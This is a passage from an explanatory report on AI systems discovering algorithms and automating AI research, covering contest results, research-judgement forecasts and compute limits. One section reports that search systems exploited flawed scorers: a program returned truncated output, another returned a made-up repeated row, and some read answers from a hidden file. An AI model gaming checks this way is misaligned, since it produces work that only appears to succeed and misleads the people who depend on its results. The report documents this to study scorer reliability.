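| Data-centre scheduling, AlphaEvolve | Google's rule in service | 0.7% of computing capacity | Not published | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini training kernel, AlphaEvolve | Google engineers' code | 23% faster | Not published | Google DeepMind |
| TriMul on A100 chips, TTT-Discover | Best contest entry | 2.06 times faster | About $500 | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| TriMul on H100 chips, TTT-Discover | Best contest entry | 1.18 times faster | Same run | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
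| MLA-Decode kernel, TTT-Discover | Best contest entry | None | About $500 | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| Erdős's overlap problem, TTT-Discover | Best published bound | 0.013% | About $500 | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| AHC039, TTT-Discover | Contest winner | 0.011% | About $500 | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| AHC039, AgentDiscover | Contest winner | 1.8% | Up to $100 | Farahbakhsh and colleagues |
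| AHC058, ALE-Agent | Best of 804 people, live | 0.08% | About $1,300 | Sakana AI |
| 27 circles in a square, Claude agent | Record from 2011 | 0.023% | About $2.50 to $15 | Cognizant |
| Consensus protocol, AI agent | Fastest published protocols | 12% to 33% less waiting | About $199 | Burgelin and colleagues |

The largest gain factor in the table is about 2. The costs exclude the work of building the systems, which was considerable for the consensus protocol.

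A small percentage improvement can still be a large share of what was possible. In AHC058, the five best people finished within 0.3 per cent of each other, so a margin of 0.08 per cent was a clear win. For Erdős's problem, the human record was 0.380927 and the best proven lower bound is 0.379005, so no method could have improved the record by more than about 0.5 per cent. TTT-Discover's 0.380876 closed less than 3 per cent of the gap between the record and the bound, and AgentDiscover's 0.38077 closed about 8 per cent.

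### Contests against people

Live contests give people and AI the same problem and deadline, so they allow a cleaner comparison than old records do. In the 2025 AtCoder heuristic final, Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's system by about 9.5 per cent, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*.

Sakana AI's ALE-Agent shows how uneven such results were. The company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in a May 2025 contest. In December it won AHC058, a four-hour contest about scheduling upgrades to machines that produce apples or build other machines. Even after that win, its rating across all its contests would have placed it only 66th among active contestants.

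During AHC058, ALE-Agent called two language models a total of 4,773 times. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected a good solution to require a kind of insight that language models lack. He found no sign of that insight in the agent's logs and thought people were still better at that part of the task. The agent won by trying a vast number of variations, some of which rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. Nochide had not anticipated that approach, though the human runner-up used a similar one.

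By July 2026, AI had pulled clearly ahead. OpenAI's system easily won that year's two-day AtCoder final, even though the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). His guess is a rare direct estimate of an AI's lead in time, but it doesn't carry over to problems people have studied for decades, because people had worked on this one for only two days.

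In the algorithm final the same week, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best person. The Decoder reports that one problem took the system about three hours, and that an OpenAI researcher said the company's models could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. A system from the chip maker NVIDIA then scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, where the best contestant scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) also reports that, on the previous year's problems, specialised training raised a small model's score from 130 to 291, and a loop of generating, testing and refining solutions raised it to 468.

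People also use program search to win contests. Takuya Akiba, a researcher at Sakana AI, was on the team that won the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, which used the company's ShinkaEvolve system to improve its handwritten code. The blog post *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, won a Japanese contest in speeding up a web service in November 2026. The agent ran without help for eight hours during the contest, but the entrant had spent more than three months building and testing the system around it. laiso considered several of the decisive changes fairly classic, such as replacing the database with data held in memory.

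AgentDiscover's results on old contests look stronger than they are. Its programs would have won all seven contests it tried. For five of them, Farahbakhsh and colleagues also compared its programs with entries submitted after the contest, and they came first in only two. In the other three, late entries beat them by finding improvements that contestants had missed under time pressure. Models may also have learned from published solutions to old contests during training, which cannot happen with a new problem in a live final.

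### The scorer as a limit

Program search needs a scorer that runs quickly. On one computer, 25,600 attempts take about seven hours if each test takes one second, but 178 days if each takes ten minutes. Users can shorten this by paying for many computers at once. The method also works best when the scorer gives partial credit. TTT-Discover in its present form cannot handle problems scored only as right or wrong, because nearly every early attempt would fail and the model would have nothing to learn from.

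The scorer must also measure what the user wants. TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity, raising its benchmark score from 0.64 to between 0.71 and 0.73. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, warned that better scores may not lead to better biological findings. The organisers of the TriMul contest had a similar concern about the twofold speed-up, because the winning kernel stores some numbers with lower precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause errors when people use the kernel inside a full model.

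A search can also find mistakes in the scorer and exploit them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues came across several while reusing tests from earlier work:

- In a signal-processing task, the scorer never checked the length of the output. A program that returned only two data points scored 0.926, while the best valid program scored 0.795.
- A task about rearranging a table rewarded repetition between neighbouring rows. A program that discarded the table and returned one made-up row many times scored 0.994, against 0.737 for the best honest answer.
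- In a task about balancing work between processors, programs were supposed to predict the next workload. Some read it from a hidden file. Others printed what they had received, so that later programs could contain the answers.

Repairing such flaws doesn't always make a scorer faithful. The repaired signal-processing test rewards smoothness so much that the true, noise-free signal scores only 0.727. The best program from each of the five systems tested scores higher than that. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, final entries are ranked on new inputs. This prevents a program from gaining by being tuned to the inputs used during the contest, but it doesn't help if the scoring rule itself is wrong.

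### Where few people had searched

Many of the gains come from problems that had received little attention or little computing power. In circle packing, for example, several systems have worked on the case of 26 circles since AlphaEvolve made it famous, and the best of them, including Cognizant's agent, all reached the same value. For 27 circles, the agent's first solver broke a record that had stood for 15 years. The pattern doesn't always hold. For larger numbers of circles, the agent fell short of the human records, possibly because its solver had too little computing time.

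A solution to Erdős's problem is a function made of flat steps. The best human solution had 51 steps, AlphaEvolve's had 95 and TTT-Discover's had 600. So part of the machines' margin probably comes from calculations that people could have done but didn't consider worth the trouble.

The chip contests are harder to interpret, because close results among experts can mean either that they were near a limit or that they all stopped at the same point. The four best human programs for MLA-Decode were within about 7 per cent of each other and TTT-Discover gained nothing, so they may have been close to a limit. The three best human programs for TriMul on A100 chips were also fairly close together, but TTT-Discover halved the time. According to the contest's organisers, it used much the same strategy as the best people but carried it out more thoroughly, combining steps that most of them had left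 separate.

### Falling returns within a search

Most searches make their largest gains early. Anthropic's kernel builder task asks for the fastest program on a simulated chip, starting from one that takes almost 148,000 cycles. AgentDiscover reduced this to 1,016 cycles with the first $25 of model use. It reached 960 after another $75, and a further $18 produced no improvement. Cognizant found that its first solver, which cost about $2.48, could already reach the record arrangement. Roughly $12 of further work on the solver raised the success rate per attempt from 10 to 14 per cent but found no better arrangement.

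Statistics explain part of this. If the scores of independent attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above. Making 100 times as many attempts therefore moves the best result only about 50% farther from the mean. A search avoids these diminishing returns when it improves the typical attempt, either by building on earlier successes or by training the model.

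A search can stall even when better algorithms remain to be found. Before building their own system, Burgelin and colleagues gave an ordinary coding agent 20 rounds to improve an existing consensus protocol. It made most of its progress in the first two rounds and ended with an average waiting time only 8 per cent below that of the best protocol it had started with. Several of its versions also stopped working after failures they should have survived. The later system, which had ready-made components, tools for proving safety and an organised library of ideas from published protocols, found a considerably faster protocol. However, the two experiments differed in too many ways to show which addition mattered most.

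### Proofs in place of a score

Some researchers think AI no longer needs a numerical score to invent algorithms. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, a system that imitates the way scientists write and review papers. One AI agent develops an algorithm with a proof of its properties, and another turns it into code. Reviewer agents then look for gaps in the proof, check whether the idea is new, and compare the code with the proof. The researcher agents revise their work until the reviewers approve it.

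This approach suits properties that testing cannot establish. Kulkarni applied it to differential privacy, a guarantee that a computation's output reveals very little about whether any one person's data was included. Running a program on a thousand examples cannot prove that it protects everyone, but a mathematical argument can. For releasing common phrases from private texts, Algorithmist designed a method that kept the guarantee and whose output was 5 to 84 per cent more useful than the standard method's, depending on the dataset.

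Algorithmist also found an error in a privacy proof published in 2020. A counterexample with only three items refuted the proof, and tests then showed that the program based on it did not provide the promised privacy. For a related problem, Algorithmist argued that an existing method is essentially the best possible of its kind. A search guided by scores could not have reached that conclusion, since failing to find a better program doesn't show that none exists.

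Kulkarni's results weaken the claim that AI can invent algorithms only where there is a scorer that is easy to run, but the reviewers take over much of the scorer's role and can also be wrong. No proof checker such as Lean has confirmed Algorithmist's proofs, so experts still have to read them. Kulkarni also notes that one of Algorithmist's extensions may follow from earlier work. A proof of privacy doesn't show how useful the output will be, so the gains of 5 to 84 per cent had to be measured in experiments.

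The work on the consensus protocol used both methods. Measurements guided the search for a faster protocol, and proofs in Lean established that, in a mathematical model of the protocol, the computers could never give contradictory answers. The proofs don't show that every request eventually gets an answer. The same work uncovered four previously unreported safety flaws in human-designed protocols. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that experts in consensus are still essential for setting up the search, steering it and checking what it produces.

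## Judgement, speed and numbers in designing AI methods

The people who steered the search for a faster consensus protocol had to decide which ideas to try. Without such help, an AI could draw on four advantages to out-invent people: faster thinking, many copies working at once, more knowledge, and better research judgement, which is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to try. Faster computers strengthen the first three almost automatically. It is much less clear that they improve judgement, and forecasts of how far AI could surpass people depend heavily on that skill.

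### Speed, copies and knowledge

Genewein and colleagues point out that current language models can take in several books in seconds, and their working memory could become far larger than a person's. Their owners can copy them as easily as they could copy a Go program. Identical copies can also pool the changes training makes to their internal numbers, whereas people have to put what they have learned into words to share it.

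Making a team think faster helps more than adding teams. A team that thinks 30 times as fast does 30 years of thinking in a year, even if every step depends on the one before. Thirty teams working in parallel can't do that, because nobody can build on a step of a proof before someone has found it. The teams also duplicate each other's work, especially if they are copies of one model, since copies tend to have the same ideas.

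Forecasters describe these diminishing returns with a power law, in which output grows as the number of copies to the power p:

| Exponent p | Output of 10 copies | Output of 1,000 copies | Output of a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 8 times | 63 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 63 times | 4,000 times |
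| 1 (no loss) | 10 times | 1,000 times | a million times |

Forethought's forecasters assume that research output grows with the number of researchers raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.6, centred on 0.3, though they know of no good evidence for the true value. The 0.3 combines two guesses. They start with 0.6 to allow for duplicated effort, then halve it because research also needs computing power for experiments, which extra researchers don't supply. In a field where tests need almost no computing power, such as much of mathematics, only the first guess would apply. A thousand copies of an AI would then produce 63 times as much as one, instead of the 8 times implied by 0.3.

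The same forecasters multiply 30 copies by a 30-fold increase in thinking speed to get 900 times the labour. With an exponent of 0.3, this much labour multiplies output by about 8. That may be reasonable when experiments delay the work, but it undervalues speed when they don't. If thinking were the only limit, the faster thinking alone would multiply output by 30.

Genewein and colleagues also expect the computing cost of running a given AI system to fall at least fourfold a year if current trends hold. At a fourfold fall each year, the same money would run about a million times as many copies after ten years. If output grows as the number of copies to the power 0.3, those copies would produce 63 times as much, which is growth of about 50 per cent a year.

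Wider knowledge, which helped OpenAI's model disprove Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, doesn't fit into such a formula. It is most valuable when the literature already contains the missing idea, but recognising that the idea applies still takes judgement.

### What AI researchers expect

Many AI researchers expect judgement to be the hardest part to automate. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often thought that having ideas would be harder for AI. Two thought that AI can easily produce large numbers of ideas, but that the problem is telling the good ones from the bad.

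One doctoral student explained why this might be so difficult. Most research ideas are mediocre, and even people with decades of experience struggle to spot the few that are extremely valuable. A model trained on past research tends to learn what is typical of that research rather than what is exceptional.

Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen first-hand how quickly earlier objections were proved wrong. But the companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and they have investors to impress. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, so the sample may lean towards people with a strong interest in the subject. The interviews also predate most of the 2026 results.

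### How forecasters put a number on judgement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models research judgement as the value a researcher gets from each experiment he or she chooses. It assumes that every step up in ability multiplies this value by the same factor. A researcher three standard deviations above the median, roughly the best in a thousand, gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher does. For someone z standard deviations above the median,

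value per experiment = 3.7^(z/3).

The model then applies the formula to a "superintelligent AI researcher", defined as one whose lead over the best human researcher in an AI company is twice that person's lead over the median. If the best person is at z = 3, this AI is at z = 9. Under the formula, each of its experiments is worth about 50 times (3.7³) as much as the median researcher's and about 14 times as much as the best person's.

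Forethought uses ranks instead. It relies on a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a million times more effective compute would improve an AI's ability as much as a rise of eight orders of magnitude in rank within a profession. Forethought assumes that the median technical employee of a leading AI company is about the thousandth best in the world, three orders of magnitude below the best. The gain would therefore be 8/3, or about 2.7, times the distance from that employee to the best person. An AI that started level with the best person would end up ahead by that amount.

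Both methods extend a pattern beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. There is also little evidence within the human range. Twelve people answered a survey about differences in judgement, and their answers implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. That fits the assumption of a constant factor, but gives no evidence that the factor stays constant up to z = 9.

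The factor of 3.7 is also uncertain. Another estimate is that a company staffed only with top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed only with median researchers. With that factor, the superintelligent researcher's experiments would be worth 39 times as much as the best person's. Pay can't show which factor is right, because top researchers also earn more for knowing trade secrets and managing teams, as Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* notes. Its author knows of no good way to quantify a researcher's quality.

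Extrapolating from ranks is especially unreliable. If ability follows a bell curve, each further order of magnitude in rank adds less ability than the one before. The best of a thousand people is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a hundred billion, a group a hundred million times as large, is only about 6.8 above. Greenblatt's eight orders of magnitude would then be about 1.1 times the distance from the average person to the best of a thousand, not 2.7 times. If each such distance multiplies the value of an experiment by 3.7, the improvement is about 4-fold instead of 33-fold. Ability might have a longer tail than a bell curve, which would favour the larger figure, but nobody can check this with data about people.

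Better selection also has a limit. Suppose one in five of the best researcher's experiments leads to an improvement. An AI with perfect judgement, choosing among the same kinds of experiment, could pick only those that succeed, which is a fivefold gain. To reach a factor of 14, it would also have to think of experiments that lead to larger improvements.

Another problem is that the model averages the judgement of all the researchers in a company. But a few senior people set the direction for everyone else, so a company already gets more from its best researchers' judgement than the average suggests. An AI that only matched those people would then add less than the model implies.

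A machine could acquire better judgement by seeing the results of far more experiments than any person, learning more from each result, or thinking longer about each choice. The first suits AI particularly well, because copies can share what they learn and companies already hold large records of past experiments. But Genewein and colleagues caution that an agent may not learn enough to make good decisions if it only watches others make them.

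How much all this matters depends on whether judgement improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With one forecaster's middle estimates in the AI Futures Project's model, it improves slightly slower, so if judgement were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of the simulations, however, the doublings get faster.

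### Can AI tell good research ideas from bad ones?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models rate research proposals the way experienced researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Four researchers rated each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a single researcher had confidently scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

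Other researchers' choices matched that preference 77 per cent of the time. AI models' choices matched it between 41 and 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Only the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored above the range that chance could explain, and only narrowly. It scored 48 per cent with brief reasoning and 60 per cent with long reasoning, which gives some support to the idea that longer reasoning can improve judgement.

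Some of the models' errors were crude. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, although raters were instructed not to focus on this.

People didn't do very well either. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53 per cent of the time. Discussion raised this to 68 per cent for the judgements they felt most confident about. The 77 per cent figure applies to pairs Baig and colleagues had selected for a clear difference.

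The correct answers are people's opinions, so a model with better judgement than all ten researchers could get a low score. A test for superhuman judgement has to compare a model's answers with what happened later. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes such a test, TastyBench, which ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations and asks models to predict which approaches will do well. A model could beat the experts on this test, but as the paper's title indicates, none has shown superhuman judgement so far. Citations are an imperfect measure because papers on fashionable topics also attract them.

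A simple calculation shows why poor judgement wastes a large supply of ideas. Suppose the true values of ideas follow a bell curve, and a judge's ratings have a correlation of ρ with those values. If the judge picks the highest-rated of n ideas, its true value is on average

ρ × m(n)

standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is how far above the mean the best of n ideas lies. As in the earlier example of independent attempts, m(n) is about 2.5 for 100 ideas and 3.9 for 10,000.

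A judge who picks the better of two random ideas 77 per cent of the time has a ρ of about 0.75, and one who does so 60 per cent of the time has a ρ of about 0.31. Choosing from 100 ideas, the better judge gains 1.9 standard deviations and the weaker one 0.8. With 10,000 ideas the weaker judge gains only 1.2, and would need about a billion to match what the better judge gains from 100. The TASTE scores can't go straight into this formula, because the test uses unusually clear pairs and measures agreement with people. But the calculation shows that a company with a huge number of AI-generated ideas and a poor way of choosing among them could end up with worse ideas than a few people who choose well.

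### Designs close to human ones

When methods are selected by their test results, AI agents sometimes match the best human methods, but usually with similar designs. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 327 human entries for six standard machine-learning tasks. They divided the methods for each task into modules and listed the choices people had made for each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. Methods at distance zero have the same design, though their settings and code may differ.

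Six AI agents then designed methods for the same tasks. Each agent tried each task once with the human papers and code and once without, for a total of 72 configurations. In each configuration, the agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics chip and could submit up to ten solutions. The table compares the best human result with the best agent result.

| Task | Measure | Best human result | Best agent result | Agent configurations that reached the human best |
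|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | Accuracy (higher is better) | 93.1% | 93.6% | 1 of 12 |
| Classifying emotions in text | F1 score (higher is better) | 0.552 | 0.564 | 8 of 12 |
| Classifying the nodes of a network | Accuracy (higher is better) | 78.0% | 77.1% | None |
| Predicting links in a network | Hits@100 (higher is better) | 0.766 | 0.649 | None |
| Forecasting, ETTh1 data | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.375 | 0.505 | None |
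| Forecasting, weather data | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.217 | 0.207 | 1 of 12 |

The agents reached the best human result in 10 of the 72 configurations, 8 of them on a single task. About 45 per cent of their designs were exactly the same as a human method's, and another 28 per cent differed from one in a single module. Only 3.2 per cent fell outside the range of designs that Yang and colleagues had derived from human work, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task. On five of the six tasks, the best agent design differed from a human one in at most one module. On the sixth, weather forecasting, it differed in three modules and reduced the error by almost 5 per cent.

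The agents' wide knowledge helped less than one might expect. Five of the six agents could search the internet, but they looked up existing methods for the task in only 2 of their 60 configurations. When the agents were given human papers and code, they opened only about 5 per cent of them. Supplying this material improved the result in 20 of 36 comparisons and made it worse in 15.

The experiment also illustrates why gains grow more slowly than the number of copies. In a typical configuration, up to ten solutions covered only three or four different designs. On average, the five most common designs for a task made up about 60 per cent of the agents' submissions. A thousand more attempts from the same agents might mostly have repeated those designs.

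Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. A day on one chip is little computing time, and the human records came from many teams over several years. The comparison also makes designs look more alike because it ignores settings and code details, which can produce large gains in speed. Most new human methods probably recombine known parts too, so testing whether the agents are less original than people would require measuring how much each human method differed from earlier ones.

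### Open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a much harder task. Two research teams had each written a paper for a leading AI conference but had not yet made it public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent received the central question of each paper, without the findings, and had to write its own paper. Members of the original teams then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

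The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed computers. But their papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

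Poor judgement explains much of the failure. The agents began with hypotheses much like those of the human teams but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One tested a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

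The agents also made poor use of good criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have changed course. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at recognising good research than at producing it, and that companies could use such reviews to train better researchers. They can't confirm this from two bad papers, because a reviewer who rejects everything would have been right both times. The weak results on TASTE cast doubt on this, although judging a finished paper may be easier than judging a proposal.

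The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the questions. Two questions are also too few to estimate a failure rate. The choice of model or software is unlikely to explain the result, though, because a repeat on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

### Tasks with an automatic score

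AI companies report much better results on tasks with a clear measure of success. Anthropic measured how much its models could speed up a piece of training code, and the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

Kirgis and colleagues list other cases in which AI agents beat human experts on measurable tasks. The company Prime Intellect reports that agents beat its human baseline at finding faster ways to train a small language model. In another project, several agents worked in parallel on a problem in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem was how to train a strong AI model with only a weaker one to supervise it. According to the project's own report, the agents did better than the humans they were compared with, though the comparison was limited.

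In all of these cases the developers reported their own results, and the agents used an automatic score to choose which attempts to keep. Yang and colleagues also used automatic scores, but they had no product to promote, chose tasks on which many people had competed and allowed a small budget. Those differences could explain much of the gap between their results and the companies'. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to work out for themselves what would count as progress, so the original authors' grades measure something different.

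Together, these results suggest that AI already has an advantage in designing AI methods when a score can replace judgement. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies can be scored this way. If most of it can, weak judgement may hold AI back much less than the two rejected papers suggest.

### Is there a ceiling near human level?

Some people expect AI to slow down sharply once it has learned what people know, because copying an ability is much easier than discovering it. Many twelve-year-olds can learn calculus, which was far harder to invent. Language models learn from human writing, which already condenses what people have found out about the world. To go beyond this, an AI has to study the world directly, and it learns much less from each observation than from a page of text. On this view, AI could surpass human knowledge, but slowly and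 with great effort.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that learning from human text limits a model to human ability. He argues that a model that understood people well enough could work out what someone with more insight than anyone alive would do. People who believe in this limit respond that human language captures only part of reality, so a model can't extrapolate from it indefinitely.

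The argument about copying is weaker for inventing algorithms than for science in general. A machine can use a proof checker or a timer to learn something that nobody has written down, often within seconds. No model could have copied the exponent of 9/4 for matrix multiplication from a textbook, because the human record was about 2.37. The argument is stronger for methods of training AI, where each new fact may require an expensive experiment.

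A second argument is that people may already be close to the best possible performance in some skills. The AI researcher François Chollet regards intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and thinks this efficiency has an upper limit. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He accepts that machines have faster processing and better memory but believes people can get most of those benefits from tools.

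Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the study with the two rejected papers, make the related argument that some outcomes depend so much on chance that even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong. They think trained people may be close to the best possible accuracy, and they don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than them at forecasting events such as elections.

People may already be near the limit of how well experiments can be chosen, as in forecasting elections, or far from it, as in chess. The disagreement among the researchers in TASTE fits both possibilities. If a proposal's success is largely luck, nobody can judge proposals much better than people do. If it is predictable, researchers who agree barely more often than by chance can't all be near the best possible judgement, and a machine would have a lot of room to improve on them. One way to find out would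 be to run both the proposals that experts prefer and the ones they reject, and compare the results.

Machines might also fail to develop good judgement even if better judgement is possible. Genewein and colleagues cite the researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep and compact ideas because they can exchange information only slowly. A machine that can send and receive vast amounts of data may not need such ideas and so may never develop them. Training on human writing seems to pass on at least some of them, but it isn't clear whether that is enough.

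Even if AI's judgement had a ceiling, its other three advantages would remain. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human level, at least when large groups of AI systems work together. A person with a fast computer still thinks at human speed, though Chollet is right that tools make up for some human limits. If an AI's judgement only matched that of the best human researcher, every copy of it would still have that judgement. By one estimate, an AI company would progress about 2.5 times as fast if all its researchers were as good as the very best, before any gain from faster thought or larger numbers.

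## Experiments and computing power as a limit on invention

Faster thought, more copies and better judgement would all give an AI more and better ideas. But testing an idea in machine learning usually requires training a model, which takes computing power, and a cleverer inventor doesn't automatically have more of it.

### Why ideas have to be tried

Anyone can count the comparisons in merge sort on paper, but nobody can calculate in advance how well a neural network will perform after training, because that depends on the data and on how billions of numbers inside the network adjust to it. Even well-understood changes combine in unexpected ways. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computation individual changes to language models save. Multiplying the separate savings suggested that a small modern model would need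 21.7 times less computation than an old design, but the measured factor was 7.9.

AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. The other 90 per cent went to experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a released model.

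An experiment can also be too small to show an idea's value. Josephson contrasts two changes to language models. Layer normalization speeds up training by keeping the numbers passing through a network within a steady range. It already helped the small networks of 2016 and is still common today. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, saves memory. A Transformer generating text stores numbers for every earlier word, usually in a separate set for each of several parallel units called heads. With multi-query attention, the heads share one set, so a model with 32 heads needs a thirty-second of that memory. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was plentiful, and saw little benefit. As models grew, memory became scarce, and developers adopted it for several large models, including Google's PaLM.

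Josephson's team then tested such changes on a model with 165 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Layer normalization and two other changes that help at every size together cut training computation by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention saved no computation, but this is weak evidence about scale, because the technique mainly helps a finished model generate text and the test measured only training. The history of its adoption is better evidence.

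Ideas can also look good in small models and fail in large ones. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said this happens a lot. Epoch AI adds that training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but became very important for larger models.

### How fast training has become more efficient

Researchers usually measure progress in AI training by how many times less computing power they need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. For image recognition, Forethought reports a 44-fold drop between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Estimates for language models are higher and much less certain.

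| Estimate | Yearly gain factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | None given |
| Language models, Epoch AI, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Language models, Epoch AI, December 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| The same study, direct comparison of models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| The same study, simpler statistical method | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Language models, Aaron Scher of MIRI, December 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |

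The ranges are so wide partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used. Some estimates compare only a handful of models, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that the computation needed for the same performance falls by a factor of five every month, or more than 200 million every year. Statistical methods use more of the data but need stronger assumptions, such as that all companies have equally good software at any given time.

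Even a tenfold yearly gain is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would have been about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts that their designs differ enough for that, and thinks better data accounts for much of the gain. Developers can, for example, train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability and took 3 per cent as much computation to train. That figure excludes the computation used to train the larger model, so the real saving is smaller.

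### Gains that grow with scale

The other explanation is that some improvements save more computation as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested this explanation by trying to reconstruct an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers began with small models, changing one component at a time and measuring how much computation the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes cut the computation by less than half. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, which includes the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with the Transformer. Adding published estimates for three improvements they didn't test (better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and networks that use only some of their parts for each piece) raises the total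 to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

Next they trained both designs at a series of sizes, in the experiment cited earlier. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 77-fold at the amount of computation typical of 2017 and, if the trend continued, would be 352-fold at the 2023 level. The other change whose benefit grows with scale is in how computation is divided between a larger model and more training data. The Kaplan scaling laws of 2020 favoured larger models, but the Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023.

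All the other changes in the reconstruction contribute a factor of only 2.6. The total factor is 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it, measured in orders of magnitude. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from using a few old inventions in larger models.

The choice of baseline can create the appearance of progress. Suppose a company trains the same type of Transformer every year with more computation but invents nothing. The model's efficiency advantage would grow by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but it wouldn't grow when measured against a standard Transformer.

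The 88 per cent depends on a long extrapolation. The Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the measured trend becomes a large one at the scale of 2023 models. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends by 25 per cent in either direction, and the two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the gain. The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned, which is harder to detect. Researchers long thought that SGD, a standard training method, was much worse for Transformers than another method, Adam, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap. The reconstruction also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and its total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it was meant to explain.

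Algorithms for training small models have also improved. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time for a model at GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

### An inventor short of computing power

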